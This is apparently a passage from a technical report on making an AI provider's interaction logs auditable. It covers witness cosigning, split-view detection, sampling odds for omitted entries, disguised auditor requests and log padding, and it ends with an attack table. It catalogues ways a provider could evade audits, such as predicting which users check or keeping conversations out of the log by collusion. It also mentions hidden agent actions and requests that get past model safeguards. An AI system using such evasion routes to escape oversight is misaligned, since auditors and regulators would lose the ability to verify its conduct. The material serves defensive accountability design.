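C's user receives an inclusion proof with two hashes, D and R₂. Hashing C with D gives N, and hashing R₂ with N gives R₄, so the proof passes. The consistency proof from noon to evening is the single hash N, which combines with R₂ to give R₄. The auditor's consistency proof is the single hash D, which combines with R₂ to give R₃. The auditor also downloads all three entries, rebuilds the tree and gets R₃.

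They can detect the inconsistency only by comparing what they have. The comparison is conclusive because the third entry is C in one tree and D in the other, and an append-only log never changes the entry at a given position. Anyone with both signed tree heads and an inclusion proof for the third entry in each tree can verify this without asking the provider for anything.

The provider also has to maintain the split indefinitely. Every later tree head for C's user must extend R₄, every later one for the auditor must extend R₃, and no tree can extend both. If anyone ever compares the two versions, even years later, they will discover the split.

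### Three ways to compare tree heads

Gossip is the exchange of tree heads among people who use a log. The designers of Certificate Transparency expected browsers to gossip but left the method for a later document. The IETF draft *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) proposed three methods.

One method sends signed timestamps back to the websites they came from:

1. A browser visits a bank's site and stores the certificate and its timestamps.
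2. On a later visit, the browser sends them to the bank's site over the same encrypted connection it uses for browsing.
3. The site discards duplicates and anything that isn't for its own domain, and passes the rest to auditors.
4. The auditors check whether the logs contain the certificates.

Returning the evidence to the bank's site doesn't reveal any new browsing information, because the bank already knows who visits. If an attacker is impersonating the bank, the browser at first returns the evidence to the attacker. The method therefore works only if the attack eventually ends and the browser can send the real bank the certificate that the bank never ordered.

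In another method, which the draft calls pollination, browsers leave tree heads at the websites they visit and pick up heads that other browsers have left there. Auditors collect heads from the same sites and request proof from each log that its heads are consistent with its latest one. A log's operator could give one user a tree head that nobody else has and later recognize the user by it. Browsers would therefore ignore heads more than 14 days old and ignore logs that issue more than one head an hour, so that each log has at most 336 heads in circulation.

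In the remaining method, a browser sends everything directly to an auditor its user trusts, such as an employer whose network the user is on. The auditor then sees the user's browsing history. Nordberg and colleagues expected this method to be the rarest.

### Why gossip never caught on

The IETF lists *Gossiping in CT* as no longer active. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) describes the draft as quite complicated and reports no known browser implementation of gossip. Browsers have no obvious way to find and contact each other, and many sit behind home routers that block incoming connections.

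Routing the exchange through websites avoids that problem but requires their owners to install software. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022), a survey of ways to audit timestamps, cites a measurement in which at most 0.015% of domains offered the necessary web addresses. In an IETF mailing-list discussion of the draft, one participant objected that the design relied on the altruism of web servers to keep auditors from being overwhelmed, and that "altruism rarely scales". An attacker could also flood the auditors directly.

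On the web, returning timestamps to the site they came from works only because the site's owner, such as a bank, wants to know about false certificates in its name. The method would be useless against an AI provider, because the provider owns the site.

Exchanging tree heads looks more promising, at least among business customers. Their gateways are always online, belong to known organizations, and could post the tree heads they receive to a shared page. A provider could make comparison very easy by signing only one tree head a day, because two different signed heads with the same date would then prove a split view by themselves. If the provider signed a new head every minute, two heads would usually differ even when everyone was shown the same log, and anyone comparing them would also need a consistency proof.

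### Witnesses that sign the tree head

A witness does the comparison before anyone relies on a tree head, so users don't have to contact each other. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed a system called CoSi for doing this with thousands of witnesses. Applied to an AI provider, the basic process would be:

1. The provider sends each witness a new tree head and a consistency proof from the last head that the witness signed.
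2. The witness checks the proof and signs the new head only if the proof is valid.
3. The provider attaches the witnesses' signatures to the tree head.
4. A user's software accepts an inclusion proof only if it leads to a tree head with enough signatures from witnesses it recognizes.

In the small example, a witness that had signed the auditor's head, R₃, would not sign R₄, because no valid consistency proof connects them. Step 4 needs no internet connection beyond the one that delivered the proof, so it protects even a user whose connection an attacker controls. The attacker can block gossip but can't forge the missing signatures.

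Syta and colleagues combined the signatures into one of roughly 100 bytes, about the size of an ordinary signature. In a test with simulated network delays, 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in about two seconds. Adding the system to a Certificate Transparency log server required a 315-line change. Collecting the signatures one by one became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, but an AI provider's log would probably have fewer. Witnesses also need little storage, because *tlog witness*, the specification that current witnesses follow, requires them to remember only the latest tree head they verified for each log.

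In CoSi, the authority whose statements need checking also publishes the list of its witnesses. That makes sense for an honest authority worried about stolen keys, but an AI provider under suspicion could pick witnesses who would sign anything. Regulators, auditors or customers should therefore choose the witnesses.

### How many witnesses must be honest

A single dishonest witness can defeat a rule that requires signatures from a majority of witnesses. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and users' software requires eight signatures. The provider shows one tree to seven honest witnesses and another to the other seven, and the dishonest witness signs both. Each tree head then has eight valid signatures.

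For the general case, let N be the number of witnesses, t the number of signatures required and f the number of dishonest witnesses. An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting tree heads, while a dishonest one may sign both. The two heads can therefore collect at most (N − f) + 2f = N + f signatures between them, and they need 2t. A split view is impossible if

2t > N + f,

which means that at least 2(N − t) + 1 witnesses must be honest.

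Detecting a split afterwards takes fewer honest witnesses. If the number of required signatures is larger than the number of dishonest witnesses, every accepted tree head has at least one honest signature. Honest witnesses can publish the heads they sign, as Syta and colleagues suggest, and anyone who compares these lists will find the conflict. This needs N − t + 1 honest witnesses. For 15 witnesses, the figures are:

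| Signatures required | Honest witnesses needed to prevent a split | Honest witnesses needed to expose one later | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A high threshold protects better against collusion but makes the service easier to interrupt. If all 15 signatures are required, one broken machine stops the log from publishing an acceptable tree head. To stay available when the dishonest witnesses refuse to sign, the log needs t ≤ N − f. Combining this with the condition above gives N ≥ 3f + 1, the bound that Syta and colleagues cite. With more than 3,000 witnesses, as many as 1,000 could collude without being able to split the log.

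### The witness networks of 2026

Existing networks are much smaller than that. Google's TrustFabric team developed OmniWitness, whose participants watched several logs, including one for software packages in the Go programming language. Keeping every participant's software and list of logs up to date proved difficult. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, the team then built ArmoredWitness, a small plug-in device with open-source hardware and software, and placed 15 of them with trusted custodians.

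The 15 devices are not necessarily independent witnesses. The same article describes TrustFabric as the single "reputational unit" behind the network and calls for more to join. An error or a malicious change in the shared software could affect every device, though the team records each software update in its own transparency log so that outsiders can inspect it.

Other operators were running witnesses in the first half of 2026, mostly for testing. IPng, which also runs certificate logs, had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs, but its production witness was still under construction. TrustFabric's page described its production witness as in preparation. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of likely bugs and says the uptime monitoring doesn't page anyone. These operators take their lists of logs from a shared project, witness-network.org, where a log's operator can apply to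 join. An AI provider could probably arrange testing quickly, but it might have to wait for operators who promise to keep their witnesses available every day.

Witnesses don't examine what the entries contain, and they would all sign a log of 993 entries if everyone saw the same one. But with witnesses, the provider can no longer use a separate tree to satisfy seven users who hold receipts. It has to put their conversations in the tree that the researcher sees, or fail to produce the proofs it promised.

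### How Chrome audits timestamps

Chrome addresses the same problem by comparing timestamps with the auditor's copy of the log. Google began this in March 2021 with users who had agreed to share browsing data in return for stronger protection against dangerous sites. That June, *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing* (DeBlasio, 2021) announced a plan to include everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against such sites.

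Joe DeBlasio described the resulting system in October 2023 in the discussion thread *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*. Users with the strongest protection send Google the certificates, timestamps and site names from a small sample of their connections. Users who have turned off Safe Browsing send nothing. For everyone else, the check protects more of their privacy:

1. Chrome selects a small share of connections and picks one timestamp at random from the certificate.
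2. It checks the timestamp against a list of common ones that Google has already supplied, which, as *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* explains, comes before any report.
3. If the timestamp isn't on the list, Chrome sends Google the beginning of its hash.
4. Google returns the rest of every hash it knows with that beginning.
5. If none of them matches and Google should have known the timestamp, Chrome uploads the certificate, its timestamps and the site's name.

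In most cases, Google learns only that the user saw one of a large group of certificates. A dishonest auditor could make Chrome reveal a timestamp by pretending not to know it. Meiklejohn and colleagues explain that the design therefore limits each browser to three reports in total. They add that nobody has established how much privacy remains after many lookups of related sites.

The audit happens after the user has visited the site. agwa.name (2018) notes that it is then too late to break off the connection and that an error message about a misbehaving log would confuse most people, so the browser has to report the problem to someone who can act on it. An attacker who controls the user's connection might block that report. Educated Guesswork adds that this arrangement makes Google the guarantor that logs have published their certificates.

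An AI version could work much the same way. The auditor downloads the salted hashes from the provider's log, and a user's software asks the auditor instead of the provider about the hash on its receipt. In a log of 1,000 entries, if the software sent only the first hexadecimal digit of its hash, the auditor would return about 62 hashes, and the software would look for its own among them. The provider would no longer learn which users check, so it couldn't safely omit the conversations of those who never do. Building a second tree for users would also be useless, because each receipt is compared with the auditor's tree. The hash on a hidden conversation's receipt would have no match among the auditor's 993 hashes.

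### What a tree head proves and what only a receipt can

Treitz and coauthor Robert Künnemann worked out which of these remedies would let outsiders identify the culprit. When a browser accepts a certificate whose contents nobody properly verified, they ask whether the checks identify everyone responsible and nobody innocent. They also ask whether the checks expose a log that hides an entry. Their answers, for certificates that someone does check, are:

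| System | Identifies the dishonest certificate authority if... | Exposes a log that hides entries? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Certificate Transparency | The logs and the monitor are honest | No |
| Gossip about tree heads | The logs and the monitor are honest | Yes, with an honest monitor |
| Auditing of timestamps | The monitor is honest | Yes, with an honest monitor |

Plain Certificate Transparency depends on honest log operators because a monitor can examine only what they show it. This is a fairly mild assumption on the web, where the operators are usually companies other than the certificate authority and an attacker needs two of them to collude. An AI provider would run its own log, so the same assumption would mean trusting the provider to be honest.

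Auditing removes this assumption because the monitor receives the certificate and its timestamps from the user. The monitor can show the certificate to the domain's owner, who knows whether it is genuine, and can request the entry that the timestamp commits the log to include.

Gossip can expose a dishonest log without revealing the certificate it hid, because a tree head contains no certificates. In the attack that Treitz and Künnemann found, a dishonest log gives a browser a valid inclusion proof for a certificate and then shows the monitor a tree without it. When the monitor receives the browser's tree head, it detects that the two trees are inconsistent and correctly identifies the log as at fault. But it has never received the certificate, so it can't determine whether the authority issued a false one or the log hid a harmless one.

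With an AI provider, the same company plays both roles, so there is no need to work out which one to blame, but what the provider hid still matters. Two conflicting tree heads prove that the provider showed people different logs, but the missing conversation could be harmless or could contain instructions for making a nerve agent. A receipt with no matching entry identifies a specific interaction that the provider promised to log. To learn what it contained, an auditor also needs the user to reveal the request, the answer and the salt. A researcher who wants a failure rate needs those contents, while a regulator who only wants to know whether the provider broke its promise needs just the receipt.

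A user may be willing to report that a conversation is missing from the log but not to reveal its contents. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) addresses the equivalent problem for browsers. As Meiklejohn and colleagues describe it, the browser proves that it holds a valid timestamp that falls strictly between the timestamps of two neighboring log entries, without revealing the certificate. The proof takes more than five seconds to produce on a laptop and is larger than 333 kilobytes. The auditor also can't tell whether two such proofs concern the same certificate, and has nothing specific to raise with the log's operator. Receipts with salted hashes avoid most of these problems.

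Treitz and Künnemann also consider a monitor that receives evidence and ignores it. They sketch an extension in which the monitor gives each user a signed receipt confirming which version of the log the monitor has seen. If someone later discovers a false certificate, the domain owner can use that receipt to show that the monitor failed to act. The extension is a model rather than a worked-out proposal, but it would suit an AI auditor paid by the provider.

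### Ten entries out of twenty

Even when everyone has the same tree head, the provider can mislead people who ask about only part of the log. *Notarized Agents* gives an example from Sello, the protocol in which online services sign receipts for an agent's owner. The owner asks the log for all of an agent's receipts, and it returns ten of the twenty that exist. All ten have valid signatures and inclusion proofs, and the owner can't tell from them that the other ten are missing.

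Receipts may be missing from search results for innocent reasons. Sello's first version uses a public log called Rekor, which supports searches on certain fields only, so a receipt can be in the tree but missing from the search index. The owner may also have searched one log when some of the receipts are in another.

An AI provider could use the same method to mislead a court that asks for every log entry from one account, unless the account holder has a late enough receipt from a chain like the one described earlier.

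Anyone who downloads the whole log doesn't have to rely on the provider's selection. Meiklejohn and colleagues calculate that the hashes alone for the 5.8 billion certificates in the logs active in 2022 would take up 185.6 gigabytes, far too much for a phone. The hashes for a log of 993 interactions take up about 32 kilobytes, and a billion interactions a day would produce 32 gigabytes of hashes daily, which a professional auditor could handle. But salted hashes don't show which entries belong to the account in question, so the auditor would also need the account holder's receipts or some label on each entry.

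Checking several logs helps if independent parties submit the entries. In Sello, an airline could submit its receipt to three logs, and all three would have to withhold it to hide the booking. But an AI provider that submits its own entries can leave the same entries out of all three logs.

The log's operator could also sign each answer, stating that it includes every matching entry as of a certain tree size. The operator could still give a false answer, but if someone has a receipt for a matching entry that was in the log at that size and left out of the answer, the signed statement is evidence against the operator.

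### Proving that nothing lies in between

A tree whose entries are in sorted order can prove that an answer is complete. Suppose an AI provider labels each entry with a customer number and a running count, and sorts the day's eight entries by label before building the tree:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 12-1 | 12-2 | 31-1 | 31-2 | 31-3 | 58-1 | 77-1 | 77-2 |

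Customer 31 asks for all of its entries. The provider returns the entries at positions 2, 3 and 4, their neighbors at positions 1 and 5, and an inclusion proof for each of the five. The customer checks that the positions are consecutive and that the outer two entries belong to customers 12 and 58. Because the tree is sorted, customer 31 can't have entries anywhere else in it. If the provider held back 31-3, it would have to present 31-2 and 58-1 as neighbors, but their inclusion proofs would show them at positions 3 and 5.

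The same method proves that an entry is absent. If customer 45 asks, the provider returns 31-3 and 58-1, which are next to each other, so there is no entry for customer 45.

Proofs of absence would make receipts more useful. In a tree ordered by arrival, a provider that can't produce an inclusion proof can only stay silent or make excuses. If it sorted the salted hashes instead, it could answer any receipt with either an inclusion proof or the two adjacent hashes between which the missing one would fall. For an omitted conversation, the second answer would amount to a signed admission that the provider had broken its promise. An honest provider can always give one of these answers, so a provider that gave neither would clearly be refusing to cooperate.

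The method fails if the provider sorts the tree incorrectly. It could move 31-3 to the very end, after 77-2. Then 31-2 and 58-1 would be neighbors, and the customer would accept an incomplete answer. An auditor who downloads all the labels would notice. Another solution is to let the label determine the position. Each label becomes a string of bits, and from the root, 0 means go left and 1 means go right. An entry with the label 101 can then be only in the place reached by going right, left, right. To prove that the entry is absent, the provider shows that this place is empty. Real systems use much longer labels and leave out the empty branches.

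Sorting also conflicts with adding entries only at the end. If customer 31 makes another request tomorrow, the new entry belongs in the middle of the tree, so an ordinary consistency proof no longer works. The provider can instead build a new sorted tree each day and add its root to an append-only log, which witnesses can check as before. An auditor with a full copy can confirm that the sorted tree contains the same entries as the main log.

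### Key transparency

Messaging services already use trees of this type. In an app with end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone gets the recipient's public key from the company's server. A dishonest company could send its own key instead and read the messages. Under key transparency, the server keeps a directory of everyone's keys in a tree and publishes the tree's root. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage introduced versions of this in 2023. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda, 2025) explains how to build a small key directory of this kind for age, a file-encryption tool, using the technology behind the Go language's log of software packages.

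When Bob writes to Alice, his phone checks that the key it received for her is in the tree. Alice's phone regularly looks up her own entry and raises an alarm if it finds a key she didn't create. These checks protect her only if both phones have the same tree. With a split view, the server could show Alice her real key and Bob a false one, so key transparency needs witnesses or some other way to compare roots as much as an AI log would.

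Sorted trees also create a privacy problem. In the example above, customer 31 learned from the neighboring entry that customer 12 had made at least two requests. Key transparency systems typically address this by replacing each name with the output of a verifiable random function. Computing this output requires a secret key that only the server has, but the server can prove to Alice that it computed hers correctly. Bob may see neighboring labels in a proof, but he can't work out whose they are, even by testing a list of likely names. An AI provider could do the same with customer numbers.

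An AI log lacks a safeguard that a messaging company's key directory has. If the company left Alice out of the directory, her friends' phones would find no key for her and she would stop receiving messages, so people would notice the omission.

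## Whether an omitted interaction reaches anyone who checks

A log that looks the same to everyone can still lack an entry. In what Treitz calls an omission attack, a log signs a promise to include a certificate but never adds it. The attack is discovered only if someone who holds the signed promise checks for the entry. With an AI provider, usually only the user holds that promise, and most users will never check.

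### How many users have to check

Suppose the provider gives every user a receipt, each user checks with probability p, and they decide independently. One omitted interaction goes unnoticed with probability 1 − p. All n omissions go unnoticed only if none of the n users checks, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one user finds a missing entry is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of users who check | 7 omissions | 10 omissions | 1,000 omissions | 3,000 omissions |
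|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 1% | 63% | 95% |
| 1% | 7% | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 35% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If a provider omits n interactions and each has a small chance p of being checked, the chance of detection reaches 95% when n × p is about 3. A provider that omits thousands of interactions is likely to be caught even if very few users check, but one that omits seven has a 95% chance of being caught only if about a third of its users check. If 0.1% of users check, a provider that omits seven interactions every day has a 0.7% chance of being caught after one day and a 92% chance after a year, when it has omitted 2,555.

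Cryptocurrency exchanges have the same problem. Some publish a hash tree of the coins they owe customers, so that each customer can check that their balance is included. An exchange that is short of money has an incentive to leave some customers out. In *LPOR*, Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026) assume that only 0.01% to 0.1% of customers check if doing so requires running a cryptographic script. If an exchange with 10 million customers omits 100 of them, the chance that someone notices is then between 1% and 10%.

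Kim and colleagues' design publishes the balances as a readable list, broken into standard amounts, and leaves the hash tree to auditors. Customers only have to find their own lines. Kim and colleagues assume that this would raise participation to between 0.5% and 5%, which would raise the chance of detection to between 39% and 99%. They did not measure any of these rates, so the figures illustrate how much an easier check could matter but are not evidence of how many people would use it.

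### Test requests from an auditor

An auditor can check without waiting for users by opening accounts, sending its own requests and looking for every one of them in the log. As with the random challenges to network traffic, if the provider omits a random fraction q of all interactions, k test requests include at least one omission with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. If it omits 1%, 300 test requests have about a 95% chance of catching at least one omission. That chance is the same whether the provider answers 100,000 requests a day or a billion.

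Rare omissions are much harder to find. Suppose the provider omits ten of N = 1 billion interactions. An auditor who sends k of the requests is like a user who always checks and accounts for a share k/N of the traffic. The auditor's chance of finding at least one of the ten omissions is about 1 − (1 − k/N)¹⁰, which reaches 95% when k/N is 0.26, or about 260 million requests. To have the same chance of finding at least one of the seven omissions among 1,000 interactions, the auditor would have to send about 350 of the 1,000.

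In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese reached the same conclusion about files in online storage. A customer who checks random blocks of a file will probably notice if the server has damaged more than about 1% of it, but would need an impractical number of checks to find a single bad block. Ateniese's remedy is for the customer to add redundant data before handing over the file. The customer can then repair small losses, and random checks only have to catch large ones. This can't protect a conversation log, because the provider has the conversations first, and nobody can reconstruct an entry the provider never wrote.

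The auditor can do better if it guesses what the provider wants to hide. Suppose the provider omits every dangerous answer, and the auditor has dangerous requests that get past the model's safeguards one time in ten. Sending 29 of them gives the auditor a 95% chance of receiving at least one answer that the provider will omit. However, 29 such requests from a new account look very much like a test.

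If the provider withholds receipts for the answers it omits from the log, the auditor can't prove the omission to anyone else, but it still knows what it sent and received. A regulator's staff could testify to that, and their word would probably count for more than an anonymous user's screenshot.

### Omissions where nobody looks

The formula for users assumes that they are as likely to check an omitted interaction as any other. Mohamed and Karame (2026), in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities*, trace this assumption to earlier researchers who studied exchanges and argued that the system stays secure if as few as 0.05% of customers check. They object that an exchange can try to predict who will check, and that a customer who colludes with it never will.

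If each omitted interaction i has its own probability pᵢ of a check, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The chance of discovering an omission depends on how often the users whose interactions are omitted check the log. Suppose 0.1% of all users check, but the provider can identify 99% of those who do and never omits their interactions. Then only about 0.001% of the remaining users check. If the provider omits a thousand interactions from this group, the chance that at least one is discovered is about 1%, compared with 63% if it couldn't tell who checks.

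A provider has plenty of information it can use to predict who will check. It knows who has asked for inclusion proofs before, who uses software that verifies receipts, and which accounts belong to universities or law firms. Auditors may reveal themselves by paying with the same card, sending requests at regular intervals, or copying their questions from published tests. Ateniese points out that attackers can adapt to an audit strategy that is fixed and publicly known.

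Independence can fail even if the provider doesn't try to predict anything. If 1,000 omitted conversations belong to only ten people, and each person checks either all of their conversations or none, there are only ten chances of detection. With p at 0.1%, the overall chance of detection is again 1%.

### Automatic, delayed and disguised checks

Software can check every receipt without asking the user. If all users had such software, p would be close to 1 and someone would probably detect even a single omission. If only some users have it and the provider can tell which ones, it can leave the other users' conversations out of the log. The software should therefore send its checks to an auditor with a full copy of the log's hashes, as in Chrome's timestamp auditing. It should also come from someone other than the provider and send the model the same kind of request as any other program.

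The provider also has to decide what to omit before the merge delay runs out, perhaps within 24 hours, but a user can check a saved receipt years later. The provider therefore has to predict who will ever check, and someone who ignored the log for years may look at it after a divorce, a lawsuit or a news report. If 0.1% of users check on the same day and 5% check within five years, the chance that someone discovers at least one of seven omissions rises from 0.7% to 30%. For this to work, users have to keep their receipts, and outsiders have to keep the old signed tree heads so that the provider can't deny what it published.

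Auditors can hide among ordinary users. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, use this idea to check whether a provider really runs the model it advertises:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model.
2. With every answer, it returns a commitment to the numbers from which the model chose its words.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like anyone else's. It identifies itself only after it has received an answer and the commitment.
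4. The provider then has to prove how closely those numbers match the ones the advertised model would have produced.

The provider learns who sent the request too late to produce a better answer for the auditor. The method is meant to catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, calculates with lower precision than it promised, or charges for too many tokens. In tests, it slowed honest providers' models by 1% or less. But it checks the computation, not whether the log is complete, so a provider could run the right model for all 1,000 requests, pass every audit and still leave seven of them out of the published log.

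An auditor of the log can disguise itself as in IMMACULATE, but should wait longer before revealing itself. In IMMACULATE, the provider is already committed when the answer arrives, so the auditor can reveal itself immediately. A provider that promises to log an answer within 24 hours can still choose what the log will contain. If the auditor revealed itself when the answer arrived, the provider could make sure to include the auditor's entries. The auditor should wait for the signed tree head, download all the hashes and look for its own. It has to reveal itself only if an entry is missing, and can otherwise reuse the same account.

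Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating less often would save it little money. In their example, the proof exposes only 1% of the cheats an auditor tests, so the auditor would need to test about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of detecting any cheating. A missing log entry is much easier to recognize, so if a provider omitted 10% of its interactions, testing 29 requests would give the same chance of detection. But a provider that wants to hide embarrassing answers has no reason to omit that many. If it omitted 0.7% at random, the auditor would need to test 427 requests.

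Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider can't distinguish the auditor from other users, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice. Instead of posing as a user, an auditor could wait until the provider has published its tree head, then draw real customers at random and ask them for their receipts from that day. The provider can't recognize these customers in advance, because nobody has chosen them yet. However, the auditor would need a list of users that the provider didn't compile, and the users with something to hide would be the most likely to refuse.

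### Interactions that no independent party sees

All these methods work only if someone outside the provider knows that the interaction took place and is willing to look for it, and sometimes there is no such person.

**Internal use.** The provider's employees use its models to write software, run tests and do research. The provider is then on both sides of the conversation, so it would be issuing any receipt to itself. The traffic doesn't pass through a customer's gateway, and an auditor can't send disguised requests from an employee's account unless the provider supplies the account, in which case it knows where to look for them. If the log's scope includes internal use, the remaining evidence has to come from attested machines or from staff. Reconciling computing time can reveal large amounts of unlogged work but not a few conversations. If the scope excludes internal use, the provider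 could omit a customer's conversation by labeling it an internal test.

*Notarized Agents* acknowledges that under Sello, an agent that calls no outside services leaves no receipts, so its owner can't tell whether it did nothing or acted where no participating service could record it. The paper sketches a partial remedy that nobody has built, in which certain services would send signed messages every few seconds during a session, whether or not the agent called them. An interruption would suggest that someone was suppressing evidence. The company running the agent could block these messages and blame the network, so the paper suggests also sending some directly to the owner. Even an unbroken series of messages wouldn't reveal that an agent had spent the session deleting files on its own machine. Only a record made on that machine could show this, and the company running the agent usually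 controls the machine.

Mohamed and Karame describe how a customer, Alice, might collude with an exchange that can't cover its debts. The exchange lists her balance as zero, and she agrees not to check. In return, she can withdraw her money before other customers do. If anyone finds out, she can say she forgot to check, and if she loses confidence in the exchange, she can still complain as a victim. Mohamed and Karame argue that a rational customer would always accept such a deal.

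An AI provider could make a similar arrangement with a user who wants a model without its usual safeguards. The provider would issue no receipt, because the user could later use it to expose or blackmail the provider. For this user p is zero, no matter how many other users check. If the user is a company, it could also bypass its own gateway, so its records would omit the interaction too and match the provider's log.

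Mohamed and Karame's solution for exchanges requires the customer's signature on every change to a balance. Auditors check that the signatures cover all changes, without seeing the balances. To list Alice's balance as zero, the exchange would need her signature on a withdrawal. If she gave it, she could no longer pretend to be a victim. In their tests with 65,536 users, the exchange could produce the overall proof in as little as one second.

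A similar rule would stop an AI provider from deleting an old conversation from an account without the user's signature, but it would do little to stop the provider from leaving out a new one. Mohamed and Karame note that an exchange can still refuse to make a change, so customers have to check once after each change they request. Every conversation with an AI model adds to the record, so users would have to check after every conversation, and a colluding user would skip the check.

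**Users who want to stay hidden.** A user who has no agreement with the provider may still be glad that a conversation is missing from the log. Some of these users would report the omission if they could do it privately. A salted receipt hides the text, but the provider can match the hash to the account and will know who complained. The private proof in *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* would avoid this, because it doesn't reveal which entry is missing.

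The same paper offers a weaker version that also reveals a hash of the missing timestamp, so that other browsers can check whether they have received it too. An AI conversation normally has only one user, so nobody else would find a match. Neither version helps when a user asked for and got instructions to make a weapon, because that user doesn't want to prove anything. An employer's gateway might still hold a copy if the conversation took place at work.

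### Padding the log

A provider can also make its failure rate look better without omitting anything. Suppose it logs all 1,000 interactions, including the seven failures, and adds 9,000 invented conversations about recipes and spelling. The failure rate drops from 0.7% to 0.07%. In general, f failures among N real interactions and m invented ones give a rate of

f / (N + m).

Omitting the seven failures would bring the failure rate to zero, but the seven people affected might complain. Padding the log gives users nothing to complain about, because every receipt still matches an entry and every test request still appears in the log, however many users check.

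Exchanges have less reason to invent ordinary customers, because each one adds to the total they owe. They can cheat by inventing customers with negative balances, which reduce the total, so Kim and colleagues allow only positive amounts in the published list. No such simple rule works for a log of conversations, because every harmless entry lowers the failure rate, whether it is real or invented.

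Receipts from outside services don't rule out padding either. Under Sello, a service could sign an old event again, creating a second valid receipt for it. Owners therefore count receipts as one event if they have the same signer, token, action, input, output and timestamp, to the second. A service can get around this rule by putting a different time on the copy.

The two-way comparison of records that Zhao recommends addresses padding. An auditor can pick log entries at random and ask the customer behind each one to confirm it. If 90% of the entries are false, the first few checks should raise suspicion. But the provider can confirm entries on behalf of invented users, so the auditor needs independent evidence that the customers exist, such as payments or signed requests from known companies. Such evidence is rarely available for free accounts.

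The provider can even pad the log with real conversations by having a script send 9,000 harmless questions to the model. At the 2,000 tokens a second assumed earlier, one chip could generate 9,000 answers of 500 tokens in less than 40 minutes. Attested machines would log these conversations correctly, and the computing time would match the log. The entries would be false only in suggesting that they came from the public. The log's scope therefore has to separate the provider's own traffic from its customers' traffic. Researchers can also report the number of failures alongside the failure rate, since padding doesn't change the number.

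### The attacks against the five views

The table is based on a reasonable version of each view. An outsider is assumed to hold the root hash of the provider's daily log, users to receive signed receipts, and business customers to compare their gateways' records with the log in both directions. For the view that unlogged use must be made impossible or measurable, the machines are assumed to be attested and their hardware protection to work. The last column covers the legal tools that opponents of complete logs prefer. A cell that begins with "If" gives the condition under which someone would detect the attack.

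| What the provider does | Own bookkeeping | User receipts | Second record | Attested machines | Samples, inspections and testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes an entry after publishing the log | Detected | If the affected user checks | If a gateway saved the interaction | Detected | If a court or inspector has an earlier copy |
| Loses 1% of interactions at random | If the attempts stay on record | If a few hundred users check | If some came through gateways | If every machine runs the approved program | If other systems' records show them |
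| Omits only dangerous answers | Missed | If an affected user checks | If one came through a gateway | If every machine runs the approved program | If an employee reports the filter |
| Omits them and withholds the receipts | Missed | Missed | If many gateways show the same pattern | If every machine runs the approved program | If an employee reports the filter |
| Omits conversations only from users without gateways who seem unlikely to check | Missed | If one of them checks later | Missed | If every machine runs the approved program | If an employee reports the filter |
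| Shows people different logs | If they compare root hashes | If witnesses sign the tree heads | If customers compare tree heads | If users check which ledger signed | If an inspector obtains both versions |
| Leaves out its internal use | Missed | Missed | Missed | If internal machines run the approved program too | If staff testify |
| Hides the work of an agent that calls no outside service | Missed | Missed | If another party records actions on the machine | If the approved program logs those actions | If the work leaves traces elsewhere |
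| Agrees with a user to keep a conversation out of the log | Missed | Missed | Missed | If every machine runs the approved program | If someone involved talks |
| Omits a conversation that the user also wants hidden | Missed | Missed | If an employer's gateway saved it | If every machine runs the approved program | If an employee reports it |
| Pads the log with harmless conversations | Missed | Missed | If the entries name customers with gateways | Missed | If an inspector traces entries to real customers |
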